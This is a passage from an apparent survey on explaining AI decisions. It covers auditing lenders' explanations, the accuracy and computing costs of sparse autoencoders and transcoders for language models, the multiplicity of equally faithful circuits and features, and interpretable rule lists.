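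Belton and colleagues note that the FCA's rules in Britain do not directly address whether AI systems can be explained. But its Consumer Duty requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their messages help customers make informed decisions. These tests check how well readers understand an explanation but do not check whether it is true.

### Short reasons and the right to contest

Lenders have good arguments for short explanations. A refused applicant can act on one or two reasons, and would probably get little from a list of every change that would have led to approval. Short explanations also reveal less about the model. Bauer and colleagues point out that firms can't expect an explanation to stay confidential once a customer has it. A lender that has invested in a better model has a legitimate interest in keeping competitors from copying it, and may also worry that applicants will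 learn to manipulate their scores.

Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish the whole model, but a much weaker reason to stop someone from checking the explanation in confidence, because a short reason can be false just as easily as a long one. If a lender tells a refused applicant that the problem is a lack of savings, the applicant can't tell whether the postcode would have mattered just as much. The lender has the most reason to leave out the information that someone who suspects discrimination needs.

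BEUC argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it, and warns that the right to an explanation could otherwise become a formality. It wants official guidelines under which firms would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and would give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse. People could then take a suspicious explanation to the authority that supervises AI systems. This would help when an explanation is vague or obviously wrong. A plausible but false explanation would give the applicant no reason to complain, so someone with access to the model has to look for such explanations.

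### Letting someone check

Bauer and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produce reports explaining the scores. They treat explanations as a public good, which benefits many people but which a single company may have too little incentive to provide. An intermediary would also take the choice of explanation away from the company whose decision is being explained. It would still have to choose among several true explanations, so it would need a published rule for choosing.

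Under the amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can already go through the authority that supervises AI systems to obtain the documents the Act requires companies to keep. Documents can show which features a model takes as inputs, but an auditor usually needs to run the model as well to find out whether a particular explanation is true.

The number of runs depends on the kind of explanation. Suppose a model uses 30 yes-or-no facts:

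| What the lender tells the applicant | What the auditor has to run |
|---|---|
| "You would have been approved with savings" | 1 altered application |
| "No other single change would have been enough" | the other 29 single changes |
| "These 15 facts settled it, whatever the others were" | up to 32,768 combinations of the other 15 facts |
| "This simple rule describes our decisions" | a random sample of past applications |

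For the last kind of statement, 400 randomly chosen applications are enough to measure fidelity to within about four percentage points. The auditor should also compare approval rates for different groups under the rule and under the model. In the example at the start of this section, the income rule approves 50% of each group, while the lender approves 70% of one and 30% of the other. The auditor could also change only the postcode on each application, which in this example would reverse half of the decisions.

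Counterfactuals are therefore by far the easiest explanations to check, and this is a practical reason to prefer them in letters to applicants. An auditor can run the model once to confirm that the stated change would have worked, and another 29 times to find out whether the lender left out a more embarrassing change, such as moving to the favoured postcode. Facts with many possible values, such as income, take more runs, but the auditor can still test the most relevant changes.

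Access also needs safeguards. The lender could give the auditor a different model from the one it uses, so the auditor needs to choose a sample of recorded decisions and confirm that the model reproduces them. The auditor must also keep the model's answers confidential, because a competitor could use them to build a surrogate.

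## Explaining language models from the inside: lost accuracy and computing cost

Someone with a language model's files can look up every number it computes but still not understand the model, because there are far too many numbers and few mean anything on their own. Researchers therefore replace parts of the model with sparse copies whose components they can label. Like a surrogate for a lender's secret model, these copies differ from the original and take computing time to build.

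### Activations, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an *activation*. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

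According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), individual neurons are hard to interpret because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a pattern of activity across the neurons, which can be present more or less strongly. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of these patterns. Researchers call the patterns features, the same word they use for a model's inputs, such as income.

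The autoencoder works in two steps, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder compares the activation x with every feature and gives each one a strength, and σ sets the low strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are numbers learned in training. People can label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces the tools that McDougall and colleagues describe, mentions a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails.

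A *transcoder* uses the same two steps to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces a computation instead of copying a result. If researchers also hold the attention fixed, they can trace how one transcoder feature contributes to another, because the direct effect is a simple multiplication. Some transcoders add a *skip connection*, a direct linear path from input to output, so the features only have to cover what a linear function can't.

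### Why fewer active features mean more error

Training minimises a sum with the same form as the one for surrogates, fidelity lost plus a price for complexity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Suppose an activation consists of three features with strengths 3, 2 and 1, whose patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Dropping a feature then adds its squared strength to the error. With λ = 2, the options are:

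| Features kept | Squared error | Share of the activation lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| the strongest two | 1 | 7% | 5 |
| the strongest one | 5 | 36% | 7 |
| none | 14 | 100% | 14 |

Dropping the weakest feature gives the lowest loss, even though that feature is present. In general, a feature stays in the explanation only if its squared strength is greater than λ, so a higher λ makes the explanation shorter and the error larger. Gemma Scope 2 replaces the fixed penalty with one that pushes the number of active features towards a target, but the researchers still have to choose the target.

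A larger dictionary can reduce the error without activating more features, because it offers more patterns to choose from. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, without explaining any of them.

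### Two measures of fidelity

The *fraction of variance unexplained* is 1 − R², calculated between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always gives the average activation. The other measure is the rise in the language model's loss when researchers *splice in* the reconstruction, replacing x with x̂ and running the remaining layers as usual. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 50% to 45%, the loss rises by about 0.11.

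The two measures can give very different results. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first has a variance of 99, but later layers ignore it. The second has a variance of 1 and determines whether the next word is "approve" or "refuse". A reconstruction that copies the first number and replaces the second with its average leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained, but it loses all the information that determined which of the two words came next.

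Where the error occurs also matters. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that unexplained variance was roughly similar at different places in a layer, but that splicing reconstructions into the residual stream raised the loss most. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything from the earlier layers to the later ones, while a single MLP contributes only a small part of it.

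One way to reduce the lost accuracy is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's final predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, ran each reconstruction through the rest of GPT-2 and penalised changes in those predictions. For the same number of active features, this reduced the rise in loss by more than half, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The activations in later layers also moved further from the originals, so the spliced model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers largely fixed this and kept most of the reduction in loss. McDougall and colleagues used a short version of end-to-end training on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders.

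### How much of the activation is missing

Unexplained variance has another weakness, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured in ten language models. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few positions. As a result, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so if w is the direction's share of the variance,

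total unexplained variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance in all other directions

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89%. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for that model explained 99.96% of the variance overall, even though they left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

They also measured autoencoders that other teams had released. The table compares some of these for the middle layers of two Google models. Those for Gemma-2-2B come from Gemma Scope, and those for Gemma-3-1B come from Gemma Scope 2.

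| Release | Dictionary size | Active features | Unexplained variance | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 16,000 | 42 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemma Scope | 16,000 | 82 | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,000 | 22 | 16.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 16,000 | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 64,000 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |

Gemma Scope 2's autoencoders are about as accurate as the older release's when the dominant direction is excluded. With 61 active features, they leave 27.4% unexplained, which is about what one would expect from the older release with as many features. Quadrupling the dictionary helped only a little. The newer autoencoders look almost twice as accurate by the usual measure, which includes the dominant direction, but this advantage seems to come mostly from the model and not from better autoencoders. The two releases explain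 different models, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### What the lost accuracy amounts to

Delisle and Tan also inserted their own autoencoders, one at a time, into nine models and tested them on Wikipedia text. The loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 2.73 to 2.81, so the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct next token fell from 6.6% to 6.0%.

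Splicing in an autoencoder at one of its 32 layers raised Pythia-6.9B's loss from 2.97 to 3.20. Pythia-1.4B, a model from the same family with a fifth of the parameters, had a loss of 3.19 without an autoencoder. The splice therefore cancelled the whole reduction in loss from making the model five times larger. This was the worst of the nine cases. For Gemma-2-9B, the splice cancelled about a third of its advantage over Gemma-2-2B.

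Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2024, after training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, the share of the increase in loss from zeroing the activation that it *recovers*. These figures are compatible because a model with zeros in its residual stream is useless, so the increase is very large. For example, if zeros raised the loss from 2 to 12, recovering 98.2% of the increase would still leave the loss 0.18 too high.

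GPT-4's autoencoder is more than two years old, and training methods have improved. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back after, which reduced the rise in loss by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 11% for the other models. But the Pythia result, from November 2026, is similar in size to OpenAI's. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one took about a fifth as much compute to train as the larger one.

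Some of the damage to Pythia may come from short training, because Delisle and Tan used only 5 million tokens, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the effect of more data on Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained with a data budget of 5 million recovered 99.5% of the loss, and those with a budget of 500 million recovered 99.7%, which removed two-fifths of the remaining damage. These autoencoders had 1,700 to 1,900 active features per token, nearly as many as the 2,304 numbers they were supposed to simplify, so the results may not hold for sparser ones.

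### Replacing every MLP at once

The errors described so far come from replacing one activation. To trace a whole computation, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each transcoder feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They called the resulting model a replacement model.

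In 2025, the largest version, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text was probably higher.

Replacements that seem good one at a time can perform badly together, because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the previous ones and errors can build up. If replacing each of the model's 17 MLPs independently had a 4% chance of changing the final answer, the answer would stay the same only about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). Real errors are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

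Newer replacement models sometimes do much better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. But it was tested on a narrow set of prompts about how AI agents store and use memories, so the result doesn't show that the same method would have improved Anthropic's 50%.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by making a corrected version for each prompt. They hold attention fixed and add back the exact error at every layer, so the output is identical to the original's. The errors still appear in the explanation, as inputs that nobody can trace further. The corrected version may also work differently from the original, as a surrogate for the lender can. To test this, the researchers changed features and checked whether the original model reacted as the explanation predicted. It generally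 did, with some deviations.

The resulting diagram can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically reduces the number of components by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The diagram also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

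### The computing bill

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions with different numbers of active features. They used over 20% as much compute as was used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and each number takes four bytes. Storing the activations for eight billion tokens therefore takes 115 terabytes for one place in one layer, and the model has 42 layers with three such places in each. Lieberum and colleagues still found storage worthwhile, because keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again to produce them.

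Gemma Scope 2 took about 110 petabytes of storage, nearly five times as much, and Google DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters for it. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base and a chat version. Those ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than eleven times as many as the models they explain.

Cross-layer transcoders have features that span layers, and their parameter count and naive computation both grow roughly with the square of the number of layers. In a model with L layers, an ordinary transcoder needs one decoder per layer. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder from each layer where a feature starts to each layer where it contributes, or L(L + 1)/2 in total. Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, needs 351 decoders instead of 26, and Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, would need 1,953. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders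 only for the two smallest models.

*Sparse kernels* reduce computation by skipping features that are zero. McDougall and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders have at least 256,000 features but a target of 50 or 150 active ones, so without sparse kernels, over 99.9% of the decoder's multiplications would involve a zero. If the number of active features stays fixed, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, L, because each active feature can contribute to more layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of L, so the parameters have to be spread over many chips. The paper's introduction describes sparse kernels as part of the solution for Gemma Scope 2, but an appendix suggests they were of little use for the type of autoencoder in the final release.

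Reusing trained models also saves time. McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer models from single-layer ones, which train faster. They went through the layers in order, selecting features from each and marking near-duplicates in later layers to avoid selecting the same concept twice. After training, the features they checked were still fairly similar to their starting values, so the single-layer models were a useful starting point.

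The cost of training a cross-layer transcoder for a small model is now modest. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for this purpose, reports training one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or about $400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Across the models tested, the library's transcoders explained roughly 70% to 80% of the variance.

Training takes computing time only once, as with an amortised explainer, but every later analysis takes more. Google DeepMind's team warns in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that tracing circuits in large models can require a great deal of computation. It suggests using dictionaries of 16,000 features instead of 262,000 for this work, even though larger ones allow a richer analysis.

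### Cheaper tools

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property, such as whether a message is a scam. A probe for Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights and a constant. A sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features for the same activation has about 75 million parameters, about 30,000 times as many as the probe.

A probe is the obvious first choice for a researcher who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. It uses the activation itself, so it can pick up information that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses. An autoencoder needs no labels and, unlike a probe, can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. Finding information with either method doesn't prove that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

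Published tests of autoencoder features often leave out the comparison with a full probe. Gao and colleagues chose the single best feature for each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. These features did substantially better than single numbers from the activation, but a probe can combine all the numbers in the activation. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features at a time. For Gemma-2-2B, these classifiers correctly judged whether a film review was positive about 90% of the time and identified the emotion a text expressed 61% of the time.

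Better reconstruction did not noticeably improve such classifiers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's improved training method reduced the error outside the dominant direction by a third but raised average accuracy over four tasks by only 0.4 percentage points. According to McDougall and colleagues, it is still an open problem to find practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simple baselines and to determine how they perform.

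The model's own neurons can sometimes replace transcoders for tracing a computation, though probes can't. Researchers can keep only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the others to zero, which takes no training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely each method reproduces an MLP's response to small changes in its input, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons. Many of the transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, and these features accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' score.

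## Different circuits and features that explain the same network equally well

A circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, but other circuits in the same network may do so too, and may reach the answer in a different way. This resembles a Rashomon set, except that the explanations of the model's inner workings differ while the model stays the same.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

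A mechanistic explanation states which algorithm a network carries out and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm first and then search the network for its steps (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

To test a circuit, researchers can remove everything outside it and measure its *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's.

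Researchers test an algorithm by swapping the network's internal states between inputs. Suppose a small network has learned the lender's two-out-of-three rule. One algorithm for this rule works out P ("income and savings") and Q ("income or savings"), then approves if P is true, or if Q is true and the applicant has the favoured postcode. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain neuron holds P. They can run the network on an applicant with an income and savings, copy that neuron's value, and paste it into a run for an applicant with none of the three facts. With P switched to true, the algorithm would approve the second applicant. If the network does too, the swap supports the claim that the neuron holds P. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

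Two other algorithms have the same form but start from a different pair of facts. All three make the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so measuring circuit error can't distinguish them, but swapping internal states might.

### A tiny network with 45,702 explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 had zero error.

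They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any value above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Either reading is allowed if the values of the later neurons are consistent with it. These choices multiply from neuron to neuron, and the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each.

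Starting from algorithms also failed to identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT. They tested only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both could be mapped onto its neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. This brings the total to 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

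The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

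Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, trained on one to six gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four and did not change significantly after that. Language models learn far more tasks than these networks but are also far larger, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations they have.

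Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. The whole network has at least that many, because any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these. The result shows that the problem also occurs with real images, but it is weak evidence about wide layers because the layers they examined had only three neurons each, like those in the XOR network.

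### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers cannot list every explanation of a language model, but they can train the same explanatory tool twice and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

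They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the features' directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

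Two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia autoencoders trained from different random seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore probably misses many features that people would find meaningful.

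In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature from one run reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder weights and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

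Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions of the next token much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

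Taken together, the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another, so they were not just noise. Similarly, a map's axes can be east and north, or north-east and north-west, and either pair can locate every point. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that sharing a plane is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

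Some kinds of autoencoder are more stable but less faithful to the activations:

| How the autoencoder limits active features | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed number per token | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3% |
| penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |

The most stable kind of autoencoder leaves about 55% more of the variance unexplained than the least stable. Using more computing time can also improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that recurred across several runs, and after brief further training it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But this method requires training all the source autoencoders first.

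Even when a feature has a plausible label, its stability still needs checking. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of those features could still score highly, but few of the features were stable.

### Circuits that barely overlap

Language models can also contain very different circuits for the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. They searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

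The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Each chose the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with only three connections. When they ruled out any one of the three, the search still found other good circuits.

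They conclude that these models normally have many mechanisms for one task, but one of their own results makes this less certain. Removing either of the two circuits reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to chance for a choice between two names, although nearly all of the other circuit was still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or each circuit works in isolation but not alongside the rest of the model. In the second case, the search may have found circuits that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

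*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) exhaustively tests small groups of neurons. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer "Scar", but the model has to identify Simba as an intermediate step. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer is "Simba", and the model then answered "Simba" to the harder question too. He tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on each of 32 combinations of question and model, using three small language models. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer to "Simba" in one of the models.

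The full group of neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 of the 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

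The way a researcher disables neurons can also produce misleading results. In a test about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons carried nearly the same signal for every question, so the test gave no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

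### One mechanism or several

Two research teams have tested whether different circuits indicate different mechanisms, and they seem to disagree. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They grouped the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models. Extracting all 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten GPU-hours per circuit.

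Most of the difference between circuits for different bands in Pythia-1.4B came from repeating the extraction with new examples. Two circuits for different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, while two circuits for the same band shared only 39%.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences affected what the circuits could do. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where they had found the extra connections and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. The lowest transfer among the five models was 81%. In the four larger models, they also swapped internal states between examples. The output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of examples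 from the same band and pairs from different bands.

To check that these tests could detect a second mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Transfer between the circuits for the two rules was −6%, so the method can distinguish mechanisms that differ this much. It could still miss finer differences, because it doesn't record the word positions at which a circuit uses each connection.

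Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied more than word frequency. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Their faithfulness score is 1 if a circuit matches the model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. They counted a transfer as failed if the score fell short by more than sampling noise could explain. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models:

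| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

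The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Continuing a repeated sequence is almost the same as Makou and colleagues' copying task, and all nine pairs for that task transferred both ways. The failures occurred in tasks that Makou and colleagues didn't test. Copying therefore probably has one mechanism, while choosing names and recalling boxes may have several. The evidence for several mechanisms is limited, because only seven pairs failed in both directions, and a one-way failure can also occur when one circuit contains everything in the other plus something extra.

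A faithful circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box problems in one data set and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

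### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit should also be *consistent*, with mostly the same parts across examples of a task, and *specific*, so that removing it damages its own task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both on six tasks and five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of parts that mattered most, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and separately for single MLP neurons.

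| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task from removing its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were consistent largely because the same components appeared whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but contained very few of the neurons that mattered for any one example. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

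The choice of discovery method affected the component circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while those that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56%. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing examples with equivalent ones can also change a circuit substantially.

How researchers score a circuit also affects how accurate it appears. Many keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all their conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

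### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss, without fully endorsing, the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, even if others would work equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard autoencoder features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

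A mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe what happens inside the network, so if two explanations name incompatible algorithms, at least one of them is wrong, even if both are useful. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different one.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests based on *causal abstraction*, a theory that requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the theory's standard definition is hard to apply to partial explanations, such as most of those for language models, because it gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Méloux and colleagues also suggest combining several kinds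 of test, which would reduce the number of candidate explanations without guaranteeing that only one remains.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its use. Someone who wants to make a model answer "Simba" needs only one group of neurons that works. Predicting the model's behavior is harder, because two circuits can agree on every tested input and differ on new ones. Controlling a model through a circuit can also have side effects. When Li and Subramani removed one task's component circuit, performance on other tasks fell about as much.

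The pragmatic view is least convincing when someone wants to show that a model cannot do something. Blocking one circuit is not enough if another can produce the same behaviour. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Finding no feature for lying in one autoencoder can't establish this, because an autoencoder trained with a different seed might contain such a feature.

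## Using an interpretable model instead, and its price

An organisation can avoid the fidelity gap by making its decisions with a model that people can read, which needs no separate explanation. The lender that approves anyone with at least two of three facts could publish its rule as a list:

1. If the applicant has an income and savings, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has an income and the favoured postcode, approve.
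3. Otherwise, if the applicant has savings and the favoured postcode, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Shortening this list can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose the lender's rule predicts perfectly who will repay, and "approve anyone with an income" describes that rule incorrectly for two of the eight kinds of applicant. If the lender adopts the shorter rule, the description becomes exact, but the lender now misjudges whether those two kinds of applicant will repay. The change replaces a loss of fidelity with a loss of accuracy, which is easier to check because the lender can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. No accuracy is lost if a simple rule predicts as well as a complicated one.

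### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. From the Florida data that ProPublica used to study COMPAS, it produced this list for predicting re-arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
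2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict re-arrest.
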